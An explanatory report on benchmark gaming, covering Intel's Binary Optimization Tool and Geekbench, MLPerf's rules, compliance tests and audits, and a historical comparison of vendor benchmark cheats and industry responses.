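TweakTown's *Intel's iBOT does more than code rearrangement* explains that Intel first examines a program in its own labs for sequences of instructions that suit its processors poorly. On the customer's computer, BOT then calculates a checksum of the program's file, a short number that almost certainly changes if the file changes. If the checksum matches a version Intel has prepared for, BOT substitutes better instructions. Otherwise the program runs unchanged.

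The main change Primate Labs found in Geekbench was vectorization. An ordinary, or scalar, instruction works on one value, while a vector instruction does the same thing to several values at once. Suppose a photo program adds 10 to the brightness of eight points in a picture. With scalar instructions it needs eight addition instructions, but on a processor that can work on eight values at once, it needs only one vector instruction. The processor still calculates all eight sums, so a program can execute far fewer instructions without skipping any work. This works only if the sums are independent. If each point's new brightness depended on the previous point's, the processor would have to calculate them in order.

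### Primate Labs' test on one laptop

Primate Labs ran Geekbench with BOT off and then on, using an MSI laptop with Intel's Core Ultra 9 386H processor. It tested version 6.3, which BOT recognised, and version 6.7, which it was about to release. Club386's *Geekbench is unhappy about Intel’s Binary Optimisation due to potentially inflated scores* gives the results:

| Geekbench version and score | BOT off | BOT on | Change |
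|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3, one core | 2,955 | 3,119 | +5.5% |
| 6.3, all cores | 16,786 | 17,705 | +5.5% |
| 6.7, one core | 2,938 | 2,937 | 0.0% |
| 6.7, all cores | 16,892 | 17,045 | +0.9% |

Because Intel let users turn its Binary Optimization Tool (BOT) on and off, anyone with a supported processor could measure how much it inflated Geekbench scores. Geekbench 6.7 also served as a perturbation test, showing whether BOT's gains survived a change to the benchmark. With BOT off, version 6.7 scores were within 1% of version 6.3 scores, so the two versions were about equally demanding, but turning BOT on had almost no effect on version 6.7 scores.

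The gain on version 6.3 varied widely between tests. According to Tom's Hardware's *Geekbench investigates up to 30% jump with Intel's iBOT*, several did not speed up at all. The HDR test, which combines several exposures of a scene into one picture, gained 28.5%. Object Remover, which erases something from a photo and fills the gap, gained 24.6%.

Primate Labs examined HDR more closely with an Intel program that records which instructions a processor executes. Over 100 runs, scalar instructions fell from 220 billion to 84.6 billion, while vector instructions rose from 1.25 billion to 18.3 billion. Primate Labs explained, in a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Geekbench says enabling Intel BOT paints an 'unrealistic picture' of CPU performance*, that BOT had replaced instructions that handle one value with instructions that handle eight. The counts fit this explanation closely, since BOT removed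 135.4 billion scalar instructions, an eighth of which is 16.9 billion, and added 17.05 billion vector instructions.

Primate Labs also reported that the total number of instructions fell by 14%. The scalar and vector counts together fell by 53%, so the total presumably includes many instructions that those two counts leave out. A 14% reduction would make HDR only about 16% faster if the average instruction took as long as before. The rest of the 28.5% gain must have come from the average instruction taking less time, perhaps because BOT also put the instructions in a better order.

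The scores did not include the startup delay that BOT added. With BOT on, Geekbench took 40 seconds to start the first time and 2 seconds on later runs, a delay that disappeared with BOT off. A program that runs 5.5% faster needs about 38 seconds of work to make up for a 2-second delay, and almost 13 minutes to make up for a 40-second one. The delay hardly matters to someone who plays a game all evening, but it could make a short photo-editing job slower.

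### From a general warning to detection

Before this investigation, Primate Labs had reported that BOT could raise some individual Geekbench scores by up to 40% and overall scores by up to 8%. Primate Labs could not tell whether a user had turned BOT on, so it put a warning on every Geekbench 6 CPU result in its online database from a processor model that supported BOT. It warned readers that the result "may be invalid due to binary modification tools that can run on this system".

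Intel's list had 13 such processors in March. BOT is off by default, so most of the flagged results were probably sound, and the warning cast doubt on the scores of people who had never used the tool. But without the warning, readers could not have known which scores to doubt. Primate Labs called the warning a workaround and hoped it would be temporary.

Geekbench 6.7, released on 7 April (Primate Labs, *Geekbench 6.7.1*, 2026), checks whether BOT is enabled on the computer. If it is, the database marks the result as invalid (Primate Labs, 2026), whether or not BOT has altered anything. The check would have invalidated the laptop's single-core score of 2,937 with BOT on, even though its score with BOT off was only one point higher.

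That is strict, but it means Primate Labs doesn't have to keep changing the benchmark. Intel could prepare new instructions for version 6.7, just as Nvidia updated its drivers to recognise the altered shaders in 3DMark03. But Nasir points out in *Geekbench 6.7 adds Intel BOT detection to spoof out 'unrealistic' CPU scores* that the results would still be invalid. Versions 6.3 to 6.6 lack the check, and Primate Labs says their scores are comparable with those from 6.7, so a vendor or reviewer could run 6.3 with BOT on and print the score beside a rival's from 6.7.

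Poole's *Geekbench 7* (2026), which announced the next major version in July, does not mention BOT. The new version is a different program, so the instructions Intel prepared for version 6.3 won't work with it, and Intel would have to prepare new ones. Signal65's *Geekbench 7 Analysis and Early Results* (2026) notes that Geekbench 7 scores are not directly comparable with Geekbench 6 scores, so an old score raised by BOT can't be usefully compared with a rival's new one.

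### Intel's case

Intel was much more open about BOT than ATI had been about Quake III or Samsung about the Galaxy S4. HotHardware's *Geekbench Warns Intel's New Optimization Tool Can Skew CPU Benchmark Results* said Intel was up-front about Geekbench in its guide for reviewers and described its tone there as "almost apologetic". Users have to turn BOT on themselves, under an "Advanced Mode" setting. Intel's public list labelled Geekbench a "Proof of Concept".

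Intel also said that BOT skips none of a program's work. Overclock3D's *Geekbench declares all Intel Core Ultra PLUS CPU benchmarks potentially “invalid”* accepted this and reported that programs produce the same output with BOT on, but called modifying a benchmark a grey area. BOT therefore differs from Nvidia's clipping planes, which skipped work, and from Intel's own compiler, which once produced faulty code for eqntott.

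Most of the programs on the list are games. Intel's *Higher FPS, Smoother Gameplay* announced seven more in June, for a total of 19. Intel put the average gain across the new games at up to 12%, with as much as 27% in Hollow Knight: Silksong. Roach (2026), in *Intel expands new game-boosting iBOT software with seven more games*, found some of the choices strange. The additions showed that Intel was still working on BOT for games after Primate Labs had begun rejecting its Geekbench scores.

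Intel disclosed that BOT changed Geekbench, but not how much. Primate Labs said that Intel's public documentation described only reordering instructions, a much simpler change than vectorization. PC Gamer had relied on that description a week earlier, when it told readers that BOT essentially reordered instructions.

Intel's choice of Geekbench is also hard to explain as a service to users, because speeding up Geekbench doesn't help anyone finish work sooner. A Tom's Hardware reader, thestryker, defended the choice as a way to demonstrate BOT outside games with a program anyone could run. A free photo editor would also have done that, and its users would have benefited from the faster code.

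### What the faster score measured

Primate Labs wrote Geekbench to represent the varied code that people run every day, some of it carefully tuned and some not. The company complained that BOT replaced this with code tuned to one processor, "measuring peak rather than typical performance". Geekbench 7 applies the same principle to multi-core testing. According to Signal65, it runs a test on several cores only if the application the test represents would use them, so the web browser test no longer counts toward the multi-core score.

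A hypothetical rival processor that scores 3,050 on one core illustrates the objection. The Intel laptop beats it by 2.3% with BOT on, scoring 3,119, but trails it by 3.1% with BOT off, scoring 2,955. A buyer who chose the Intel laptop for its higher score but used only programs that BOT doesn't support would have the slower computer for her purposes, even though both scores she compared accurately measured speed in Geekbench.

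Some readers thought the fault lay with Geekbench. When wakuwaku argued in the comments on the Tom's Hardware article that a benchmark should use vector instructions only as much as real programs do, bit_user replied that HDR processing and object removal are standard uses for such instructions, and was surprised that Primate Labs had not vectorized these tasks more thoroughly. If most photo software already uses vector instructions for this work, Geekbench underestimates how fast that software will run on a modern processor, and the score with BOT on may be closer to the truth. Counting the vector instructions in a few popular photo editors, as Primate Labs did for HDR, would help to show whether it does.

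Even if bit_user is right, Primate Labs should fix the code for every processor. BOT improved the code only on Intel's processors, though AMD's also have vector instructions that could have sped it up.

Another reader, JamesJones44, asked where Primate Labs would draw the line, since some processors have special instructions that others lack. Primate Labs does let Geekbench use such instructions. Version 6.5, for example, began using Arm's instructions for matrix arithmetic on Windows computers with Arm processors. But any developer can use those instructions to make a program run faster on every processor that has them, whereas BOT helps only the programs on Intel's list.

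Intel could answer the objection by supporting far more programs. It has said that it limited the first list to programs it had rigorously tested, to reduce the work of checking them. It also said that every new version of a game may create problems. Because of the checksum, an ordinary update could remove the gain until Intel prepares new instructions, if BOT treats games as it treated Geekbench 6.7. The list has grown by seven games in about three months, so a typical buyer will probably keep using mostly unsupported programs for years.

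SPEC's written test for benchmark specials would not easily settle whether BOT is one. BOT's checksum is a clear case of signature detection, which counts against it. But if the same kind of rewriting makes a game more than 1.75% faster, and SPEC accepts the game as a real program, that counts in BOT's favour, and the committee would have to use its judgement.

### SPEC's rule on run-time optimization

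SPEC has a more specific rule for systems that optimize a program while it runs. Rule 3.8 of SPEC CPU 2026, the suite that SPEC (2026) released on 5 May, allows this only if the tester discloses it and uses it for the whole suite, and the system does not carry over information about a particular program to a later run.

The last condition is necessary because a benchmark repeatedly runs the same programs on the same data. A system that stored information about them could get faster with each run, but a user whose work keeps changing would see much less improvement.

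BOT could meet the first condition if the tester reported that it was on. It could formally meet the second if the tester left it on for every program in a suite, but it would change only the programs that Intel had prepared for. It would fail the third because it recognises programs by their checksums, which SPEC forbids. Intel does the learning in its own labs beforehand, so BOT can apply the results even the first time a customer runs a program.

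Primate Labs could have published BOT scores separately, as SPEC does with peak scores. Readers could then have compared the processor's speed on ordinary software with its speed on code Intel had tuned. But SPEC lets every vendor tune for peak scores, while only Intel can add programs to BOT's list, so a peak category in Geekbench would have had few entries from other vendors.

Rule 3.8 would allow a better version of the tool. It could monitor any program as it runs, find a loop that handles one value at a time, and vectorize it during the same run. The time this took would count against the score, and a photo editor that Intel had never seen would get the same optimization as Geekbench.

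## MLPerf's rules and compliance tests for machine-learning speed

SPEC, Futuremark and Primate Labs mostly tightened their rules after a vendor found a gap in them. MLPerf, a set of speed benchmarks for machine-learning systems, came late enough for its rules to draw on their experience. Its early rules for inference, MLPerf (2019), include the sentence "Benchmark detection is not allowed" and separately ban software that encodes any information about the test data. ATI's Quake III driver would have broken the first rule, and the Intel compiler that SPEC ruled against in 2024 would have broken the second.

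MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs MLPerf and publishes new results about every six months. MLPerf Training measures how quickly a system trains a model to a target accuracy. MLPerf Inference measures how quickly a system runs a trained model, for instance to label pictures or answer questions.

### What a vendor submits

Vendors run the inference benchmarks on their own machines with LoadGen, an MLPerf program that sends queries and times the replies. In the "offline" scenario, LoadGen sends all the inputs at once and measures how many the system processes per second. In the "server" scenario, queries arrive at random moments, as they would from users, and the system has to answer nearly all of them within a time limit. A separate run checks the accuracy of the answers.

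A vendor submits its code, scripts and logs with a description of the hardware. Under MLPerf's submission rules, a system counts as "Available" only if customers can buy or rent it and can get the software that largely determines its speed. That software may be a compiled file, which competitors can run but not read. A vendor may enter unfinished hardware as a "Preview", but it must soon enter the finished product and match the earlier speed, or MLPerf marks the preview as invalid.

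MLPerf publishes a separate result for each model and scenario, with no overall score, so a trick on one model raises only that model's result. In contrast, optimizing matrix300 raised IBM's overall SPEC score. But MLPerf's 2019 rules let vendors enter any combination of models and scenarios, so they could leave out the ones their hardware handled badly.

In the closed division, every vendor must run a model equivalent to MLPerf's own, with the same weights (the numbers the model learned in training). In the open division, vendors may retrain the model or use a different one, so buyers can't compare those results directly. An open result can still take as much work as a closed one. In 2025, AMD entered open-division results that it said met every closed-division rule.

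### Lower precision within an accuracy limit

Closed-division vendors can still change a great deal, including how precisely the system stores numbers. Under the 2019 rules, vendors received the weights as 32-bit numbers. Quantization converts them to a shorter format, so the chip has less data to move and can often do more calculations at once. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, for example, a vendor could store each one as a whole number from −127 to 127. A weight of 0.3 would become 38, which the system would read back as 38/127, or about 0.299. Each weight would take up 8 bits instead of 32, but the small rounding errors can add up and change some answers.

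MLPerf lets vendors trade quality for speed, as ATI secretly did in Quake III, but it limits how much accuracy they can give up and requires them to publish the method. In 2019, the image-labelling model ResNet-50 was right 76.46% of the time with 32-bit numbers, and a submission had to reach 99% of that, or 75.70%. On 50,000 pictures, this allows about 382 extra mistakes. Some later benchmarks also have a stricter version that requires 99.9%.

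A vendor could try to hide a better set of weights inside its quantization method, so the 2019 rules required the description of the method to be "much much smaller" than the weights it produces. nvashutoshd (2025), a contributor to the rules, later proposed an explicit list of what vendors must document.

Accuracy is harder to define for language models because they can answer the same question in many ways. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, MLCommons (2026) combined mathematics, programming and graduate-level science questions, and ran them several times to find a reliable accuracy threshold.

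Without such a target, commercial services can lose accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) tested 103 services that run open models for customers, and 24 were statistically less accurate than the same model on Artificial Analysis' own machines. The company said that providers trade accuracy for speed and lower costs, and sometimes ship bugs.

The 2019 rules also listed particular techniques that closed-division vendors could and couldn't use:

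| Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|
| Choosing a different precision for each operation | Discarding weights that are not zero |
| Replacing a calculation with a mathematically equivalent one | Changing the weights during the timed run |
| Deleting calculations whose results nothing uses | Storing queries or answers for reuse |
| Processing queries out of order, where the scenario permits | Merging identical queries |
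| Changing how many queries the system handles together | Using knowledge of LoadGen to predict busy and quiet periods |

The third permission explicitly let vendors delete the step in which ResNet-50 calculates probabilities that the benchmark never uses. This settled in advance the kind of argument that Microsoft and Mozilla had over SunSpider.

The ban on stored answers made sense because LoadGen repeats its queries far more often than most users would. If it draws 270,336 queries from 1,024 pictures, each picture appears 264 times on average. A system that stored its answers could run the model 1,024 times and look up the rest.

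Real services can use caching too. MLPerf Endpoints, a benchmark first released in November 2026, includes long coding tasks carried out by AI agents. At every step, an agent sends its growing conversation back to the model. NVIDIA (2026) reports that the median conversation length rises from about 30,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, to about 200,000 by the 300th response. Nvidia openly used prefix caching, which keeps the intermediate results for the part of a conversation that the system has already processed. Customers' agents also resend their earlier conversation, so they benefit from this caching too.

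### The compliance tests

Vendors must also run compliance tests on their closed-division inference entries. According to MLPerf's instructions, the vendor puts a file called audit.config in the benchmark's folder and runs the benchmark again. LoadGen finds the file and changes its behaviour, and a script then checks the results. By September 2025 the tests in use were TEST01, TEST04 and TEST06. In 2024 the rules had also required TEST05.

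TEST01 checks the answers a system gives during a timed run. LoadGen normally keeps no answers from that run, because it measures accuracy separately. A cheating system could therefore run the full model when LoadGen checks accuracy and return quick guesses when it measures speed. For TEST01, LoadGen records a random sample of answers during the timed run, and a script compares them with the answers from the accuracy run. The speed in this test must also be close to the submitted result, normally within 10%. Rounding can make the answers differ slightly even without cheating. If they do, the vendor can still pass by showing that the two sets are about equally accurate.

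TEST04 checks for stored answers by sending the same input repeatedly. A system that does the full calculation each time should run at nearly the same speed, while one that reuses stored answers becomes much faster. A system fails if it beats its submitted speed by more than about 10%. The test works only when every input takes about the same time, because a language model that stores no answers would also speed up if the repeated input happened to be a short sentence. MLPerf therefore requires TEST04 for ResNet-50 and an image generator but not for BERT, a language model that reads texts of different lengths.

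TEST05 changes the random seeds, the starting numbers from which LoadGen works out which queries to send and when. An engineer who knew the original seeds could tune the system for the exact sequence, including its busiest moments. With new seeds, that system would slow down, whereas one without this tuning should stay within about 10% of its submitted result. Under the 2024 rules, vendors also had little time for such tuning, because they received the official seeds only a week before the deadline.

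TEST06 applies to several large language models, whose speed MLPerf measures in tokens per second. A system that writes 200 tokens but reports 250 inflates its speed by 25%. A system could also inflate its speed by adding meaningless tokens after the answer has ended. LoadGen records a small number of answers during a timed run, and the test's script counts their tokens. To pass, a system must report the actual number of tokens, and each answer may contain at most one end marker, in the last position. If the system reports the first token separately, to show how soon the user sees a reply, that token must match the start of the full answer.

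TEST06 does not check whether the answers are right, so it would not catch a language system that wrote fluent nonsense during the timed run. MLPerf Endpoints reduces this risk by comparing the agents' actions with reference values while it measures speed.

A system could defeat all these tests by looking for audit.config and following the rules only when the file is present. A reviewer might find this logic in the submitted code, but probably not inside a compiled library. MLPerf describes the tests as a basic check that can reveal anomalies. A vendor whose system fails a test must give the review committee an adequate explanation.

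### Review by competitors

Each vendor must review at least one other submission. MLPerf ranks vendors by how many results they entered and pairs those next to each other in the ranking, so vendors with many results review each other's work. A reviewer who finds a violation files an objection citing the lines of code and the rule. The vendor can then fix the problem. If it doesn't, the committee can move the result to the open division or have it withdrawn.

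The committee tries to reach "grudging consensus" and votes if it can't. Each vendor has one vote, even when its own submission is at issue. MLPerf accepts this because the vendor's competitors also vote. The voting rule protects a small company less well if several larger ones share an interest in excluding its result.

The committee may overlook a fault that changes performance by less than 2% and does not affect which system ranks higher, if the vendor promises to correct it next time. Any MLCommons member can object after publication, but the threshold is then 5%. A violation that changes performance by 4% might force a correction if a competitor found it during the review, but not if someone found it a month later.

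The public learns very little about these disputes. The committee's discussions and votes are confidential, as are investigators' reports on published results. Vendors can withdraw results shortly before publication, and MLCommons later deletes the private repository that contains the objections. Outsiders can't tell how often a competitor has forced a correction or withdrawal, or which tricks vendors have tried. SPEC, by contrast, published its ruling against Intel's compiler.

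### Removing a layer to expose stored answers

MLPerf also audits some submissions. The procedure in *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (Jiang, 2022) takes between four hours and several days. The auditor signs a confidentiality agreement, connects to the vendor's system and checks that its parts match the published description. The vendor downloads the submitted code and runs whichever benchmarks the auditor chooses. The new results should be within 2% of the originals.

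The auditor can then ask the vendor to damage the model slightly, for example by removing a layer that turns negative numbers into zeros. A system that really runs the model should give many wrong answers at about the same speed. If it stays accurate, it is probably returning stored answers. If it becomes much slower, its software may have been tuned to recognise the original model.

The guidelines also require the vendor to show that its optimizations work on other models, or on the same model with different dimensions. Like SPEC's Test B, this requirement tests whether the optimizations would benefit anyone outside the benchmark. It is less exact than Test B because Jiang sets no minimum speedup and lets the auditor decide what is convincing.

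### Who takes part and who can match the results

Observers have complained for years that too few companies submit results to MLPerf. HPCwire's *Nvidia Dominates MLPerf Inference, Qualcomm also Shines, Where's Everybody Else?* (2022) listed several chip makers that had not taken part. In the April 2026 inference round, only Nvidia submitted results for every model. In *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*, taekim reported that AMD had no result for DeepSeek-R1, the most advanced model, and that Google had entered none of its own chips for the second round in a row. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) found the results only partly comparable because Nvidia, AMD and Intel used different configurations, models and scenarios.

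Taking part requires a lot of work. Vendors must register and start attending meetings eight weeks before the deadline, run the extra tests, and then spend several weeks answering objections and reviewing a competitor. They don't need expensive hardware, since MLCommons' *Submission Rules* mention past results from a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer. But the largest entries are far beyond a small company's means. AMD and the cloud company Crusoe used 512 graphics processors in the inference round of September 2026, and *MLPerf Training v6.1* (Schilling, 2026) reported that Nvidia used up to 10,240 for training in November.

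Critics also doubt that customers can match results from software tuned by the vendor's engineers. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* credits software alone with making one system up to 2.7 times as fast between two rounds. A customer who kept the old software might get only 37% of the new speed. But the rules require the software for an Available system to be public, so she can install the new version. AMD publishes instructions for repeating its results, with settings prepared for a particular model, scenario and chip. NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference* reports that AMD's partners came within 4% of AMD's results. That is good evidence that other companies can reproduce them, though the partners included Dell, HPE and Oracle, which have far more expertise than most customers. The partners also ran MLPerf's models, and a customer with a different model would have to tune the software herself.

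Even without cheating, the size of a vendor's lead depends heavily on what the benchmark measures. In September, Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system was up to 2.5 or 3.7 times as fast as its predecessor, GB300, depending on the test. Rißka pointed out in *MLPerf Inference v6.1* that the new chip can draw 2,300 watts and the old one at most 1,400. Per watt of maximum power, the lead shrinks to 1.5 or 2.3 times.

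Two months later, Nvidia advertised a lead of more than ten times per kilowatt in MLPerf Endpoints. The comparison required an average speed of at least 50 tokens per second for each user. The Vera Rubin system handled 1,024 requests at once and produced 410 tokens per second per kilowatt, while the older GB300 system handled 48 requests and produced 37. A customer who could accept slower replies could give the GB300 more requests at once, which would probably narrow the gap.

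The Vera Rubin result was also provisional, because it appeared in MLPerf Endpoints before competitors had finished reviewing it. In 1993, the TPC stopped database vendors from publishing unaudited results.

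## Which industry responses worked

MLPerf started with several defences that other benchmark owners had added one at a time, usually after a dispute. The table compares the cases behind those disputes. "Delay" is the time between the release of the product or its scores and the first public exposure.

| Case | Recognised or exploited | What the product did | Inflation or gain | Who found it, and how | Delay | Response | Did it return? |
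|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| matrix300, 1991 | One line of matrix arithmetic | Reordered the work | Overall score up 25%, inflation probably near zero | Anyone reading SPEC's per-program results | None | SPEC dropped the program | Tuning moved to eqntott |
| Intel and eqntott, 1995 | Code of one function | Inserted faulty hand-tuned code | 15–18%, mostly from a bug | Motorola, from the compiled program | 4 months | Intel corrected its scores, SPEC dropped the program | Similar case in 2022 |
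| Oracle, 1992 | Simplicity of TPC-A | Skipped undo information | Nobody isolated it | Tandem, from the manual | 2 months | TPC banned specials | None known |
| ATI and Quake III, 2001 | File name | Lowered picture quality | 18% | HardOCP, by renaming the game | About a week after reviews | ATI replaced the driver | Yes, in 3DMark03 |
| Nvidia and 3DMark03, 2003 | Shaders, loading screen | Skipped work, swapped shaders | 24% | Testers with a free camera, then Futuremark | Under 4 months | Altered build, then approved drivers | Probably, in the next driver |
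| Intel and 3DMark Vantage, 2009 | File name | Moved work to the main processor | 37% | AMD's tip, then renaming | Unknown | Futuremark did not approve the driver | Yes, but disclosed and optional |
| Internet Explorer 9, 2010 | Unused calculation | Deleted it | About tenfold on one test | Mozilla engineer, by adding a statement | Under 2 months | WebKit rewrote the test | None known |
| V8 and Octane, to 2017 | Quirks of several tests | Took narrow shortcuts | About 15% on one test | V8's own engineers | Unknown | V8 team retired Octane | None known |
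| Galaxy S4, 2013 | App names | Raised clock frequency | 14% on one test | Forum user and AnandTech, from clock readings | 3 months | Publicity, private test copies | Yes, on the Note 3 |
| OnePlus 5, 2017 | App names | Held cores at full speed | 5% | XDA Developers, with a disguised copy | Around launch | Publicity | Dropped on the 5T |
| Huawei, 2018 | App names | Lifted a power limit | Up to 91% on one test | AnandTech, with private copies | About 5 months | Delisting, public performance mode | None known |
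| MediaTek, 2020 | App names | Sped up memory and processor | 30% | AnandTech, with an anonymous copy | Up to 4 years | Publicity | None known |
| OnePlus 9 Pro, 2021 | Names of popular apps | Slowed those apps | 25% in Geekbench | AnandTech, with disguised tests | 3 months | Delisting | None known |
| Galaxy S22 and older models, 2022 | Names of games | Slowed those games | 54–85% | Users, then Geekbench's developer | Up to 3 years | Delisting, off switch, lawsuits | None known |
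| Intel's compiler, 2022 | Code and data of xalancbmk | Applied a narrow transformation | Roughly 1–4% | SPEC, which did not say how | About 2 years | SPEC marked the results | Intel had already removed it |
| Intel's BOT, 2026 | File checksum | Substituted faster instructions | 5.5% | Intel disclosed it, Primate Labs measured it | None | Geekbench flags the results | Intel still offers it |

The inflation figures can't be ranked, because some are for an overall score and others for a single test, but how long each cheat lasted is easier to compare. Reviewers caught most of the drivers and phones within months, since anyone with the product could rename the benchmark and run it again. Intel's compiler transformation lasted about two years before SPEC's ruling, and MediaTek's list of benchmarks may have gone unnoticed for four. In both cases the evidence was inside software that few outsiders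 had reason to examine.

### Changing the benchmark or its inputs

Half of the products in the table recognised apps by name. Changing the benchmark's name exposed most of them, though testers had to give it a popular app's name to catch the OnePlus 9 Pro and the Galaxy S22. Renaming the benchmark does almost no harm to honest vendors, because a product that ignores names should score the same. But renaming does not expose something like Oracle's discrete transactions, which did not depend on recognising the test.

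Once an altered benchmark is published, vendors can update their software to recognise it. Nvidia's next driver restored nearly all the points that its cards had lost on Futuremark's altered build. An altered copy that reviewers keep private stays useful for longer, but vendors can't check the scores it produces.

Changing the input data catches other tricks. The free camera exposed Nvidia's clipping planes, and different data could have exposed Intel's faulty eqntott code. Hidden data would also make it much harder to tune a compiler the way Intel tuned its own for xalancbmk, but it would not stop a phone from raising its clock frequency when a benchmark opens.

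The main drawback of keeping test data secret is that other people can't repeat the test. As a compromise, MLPerf's 2024 rules withheld the official random seeds until a week before the deadline. Good replacement data can also be hard to find. Mashey recalled that almost every realistic input for SPICE, a circuit simulator in SPEC's first suite, was a company secret. SPEC used a longer input that turned out to be "massively atypical" of normal work.

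SPEC had similar trouble in 1995, when three of its integer programs had become too quick to time accurately. *SPEC95 Retires SPEC92* (Case, 1995) reported that eqntott finished in three seconds on the fastest machines, so an error of half a second could change its result dramatically. SPEC couldn't find suitable larger inputs, and running the small ones 100 times would have made the programs use the cache unrealistically, so it dropped all three.

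### Checking the answers

Checking every frame during the timed run could have caught ATI's blurrier textures and Nvidia's substitute shaders. It would have missed the clipping planes, because the picture was complete as long as the camera stayed on its path. It would also have missed the cheating on every phone in the table, since all of them produced correct results.

SPEC's output check had missed Intel's error in eqntott. Mashey recalled a different failure with a spreadsheet program called sc, where SPEC had checked too little and "somebody got clever". The program relied heavily on library routines for displaying text, whose behaviour was poorly defined. In September 1994 SPEC moved to prescribe a common version of these routines.

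Strict checking can also exclude good tests. One candidate for SPEC's first suite, a program that laid out a chip, ran easily on every system but produced three slightly different layouts, all of them acceptable. The layouts differed because the program made yes-or-no decisions that depended on the last digit of a calculation, and that digit varied between machines. According to Mashey, SPEC therefore had to leave out an otherwise excellent benchmark.

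### Rules, disclosure and review by competitors

A written ban was the only response in the table that dealt with Oracle's option, which gave correct answers and was openly documented. But rules are usually written after the trick they ban has appeared. Microprocessor Report's *Stupid Compiler Tricks* (1993) criticized some vendors for converting the numbers in SPEC programs to a larger format because their new chips handled it faster. SPEC's current rules forbid most compiler settings that change the size of a data type.

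Vendors can also shift their gaming to parts of a benchmark that the rules cover less well. IT Jungle (2004) reported that some of the worst gaming of TPC-C by then involved the prices vendors quoted for the tested equipment, not its speed.

Rules achieve little without enforcement. SPEC required vendors to publish the result for every program alongside the overall score, but Slater complained in 1992 that many didn't. Strict enforcement is also difficult, because honest engineers learn from benchmarks too. Berenson, who had pushed for the TPC's ban, admitted on hal2020 that every database product, including DEC's, had features inspired by TPC tests, and that some of these features were of fairly narrow use. A ban therefore needs someone to judge each case, and honest vendors have to spend time defending useful features.

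Disclosure makes that judgement easier, as Intel's openness about BOT did for Primate Labs. Under SPEC's rules, if a licensee publishes a score without marking it as an estimate, any SPEC member can ask for the full record of the test, which must be available within ten working days. SPEC gives the example of a company that advertises a score of 1,000. A competitor that learns from the record that the company used 50 chips can point out that its own machine scores 999 with 25.

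Requiring results to be reproducible stops a vendor from using a specially prepared machine or a compiler that customers can't get, but scores can still be inflated. For example, anyone who ran the same benchmark on a Galaxy S4 would have reproduced Samsung's boosted score.

Meeting these requirements takes time and money, which is hardest on small companies. Shanley wrote that companies spent hundreds of thousands of dollars, sometimes millions, running TPC benchmarks. A complete run of SPEC's 1995 suites took 48 hours on the reference machine, and Case noted that the compulsory baseline score needed a second run.

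Competitors are good investigators because they have the expertise and a reason to look. Motorola, Tandem, AMD and Mozilla each helped to expose or challenge a rival in these cases. Competitors have less reason to complain about a trick they use themselves, which may be why special treatment of eqntott spread so widely. They can also bring weak complaints to damage a rival, so someone else has to check the evidence.

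Reviewing results before publication also helps. Shanley considered the TPC's switch to auditing in advance very effective at stopping most bad results. As a TPC executive he wasn't a neutral judge, but a score rejected before publication can't mislead anyone. Futuremark's list of approved drivers also relied on checking in advance.

### Marking, delisting and replacing

A benchmark's owner can mark or remove any kind of inflated result it knows about. The penalty works best when buyers consult the owner's database, since old advertisements and reviews will still show the original score. In response to delisting, Huawei agreed to give all users access to the faster mode.

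Marking results can also harm people who did nothing wrong. Primate Labs' *Geekbench 6 and Intel's Binary Optimization Tool* (2026) announced a blanket warning that had this effect before Geekbench could detect the tool.

Replacing the benchmark is the only response that deals with both cheating and legitimate tuning that has made a test unrepresentative, as happened with matrix300. TPC-A scores rose from 33 transactions per second in the first result to a high of 3,692. Shanley did not believe that real systems had improved by as much, and attributed part of the increase to vendors learning from one another how best to run the benchmark.

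Replacing a benchmark suite leaves buyers unable to compare new scores with old ones, and after SPEC's 1992 update vendors kept quoting the old suite. SPEC handled the next change better. According to Case, it planned to label SPEC92 results obsolete from March 1996 and stop publishing them after September. It also chose a very different scale, on which a machine that had scored 100 for integer work would score only about 2 or 3, so nobody could easily pass off an old score as a new one.

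A new suite helps only until engineers learn its weaknesses. SPEC replaced each of its first two suites after about three years, but kept SPEC CPU 2017 for nearly nine. Intel's transformation of xalancbmk, one of the programs in that suite, appeared about five years after the suite's release. Replacing the suite earlier might have reduced the incentive to tune for that program, though every vendor would have had to retest its machines sooner.

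### The Pentium 4 lawsuit and the FTC's order

None of these technical checks would have detected the conduct alleged in a class action over Intel's first Pentium 4 processors. According to Truth in Advertising's *Pentium 4 Processor*, the plaintiffs alleged that Intel secretly wrote new benchmarks that favoured the chip and released them as the work of an independent third party. They also accused Hewlett-Packard (HP) of helping. Renaming such a test would not change its results, because the bias comes from the choice of workload and not from the chip recognising the benchmark, so buyers would need to know who wrote the test.

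Intel and HP denied wrongdoing. According to a settlement notice reposted as *Intel Pentium 4 Settlement*, Intel maintained that the benchmarks measured the processor fairly. A state court judge preliminarily approved the settlement in July 2014, more than 13 years after the chip went on sale. *Intel and HP Pentium 4 Class Action Lawsuit* states that Intel would pay $15 to each eligible buyer and donate $4 million in products or money for educational uses. Spicer (2014) reported that buyers needed no receipts and that the total had no cap, so the cost to Intel depended on how many people claimed.

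In its antitrust case against Intel, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Intel had designed its compiler to produce code that ran more slowly than necessary on competitors' processors, and had not told customers that this explained much of the difference in speed. A benchmark built with that compiler could therefore make a rival's chip look slower than it was.

The FTC's *Decision and Order*, which settled the case in 2010, required Intel to disclose which optimizations it reserved for its own chips, but did not require it to treat other processors equally. Whenever Intel cited a benchmark in its marketing, it also had to warn that the software "may have been optimized for performance only on Intel microprocessors", or link to the warning if space was short.

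Intel settled with the FTC without admitting a violation or paying a fine. It had to offer up to $10 million in total to compiler customers who had been harmed by relying on its claims and decided to recompile their programs with another company's product. *Intel Settles With the FTC* (Smith, 2010) lists another $2 million for consultants to monitor compliance. People who had bought computers because of misleading benchmarks could not claim from the fund.

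The compiler disclosures were useful to programmers, who could choose another compiler. The benchmark warning was much less useful because Intel had to attach the same general wording to every score, so readers could not tell which scores were misleading.

### Whether exposure deters vendors

Published accounts of these cases do not measure whether exposure reduced a vendor's sales, and they cite no study that does. A study could compare sales of a phone whose vendor was caught cheating with sales of other phones that used the same chip, before and after the cheating was reported. Price cuts and new models would still make the effect hard to isolate.

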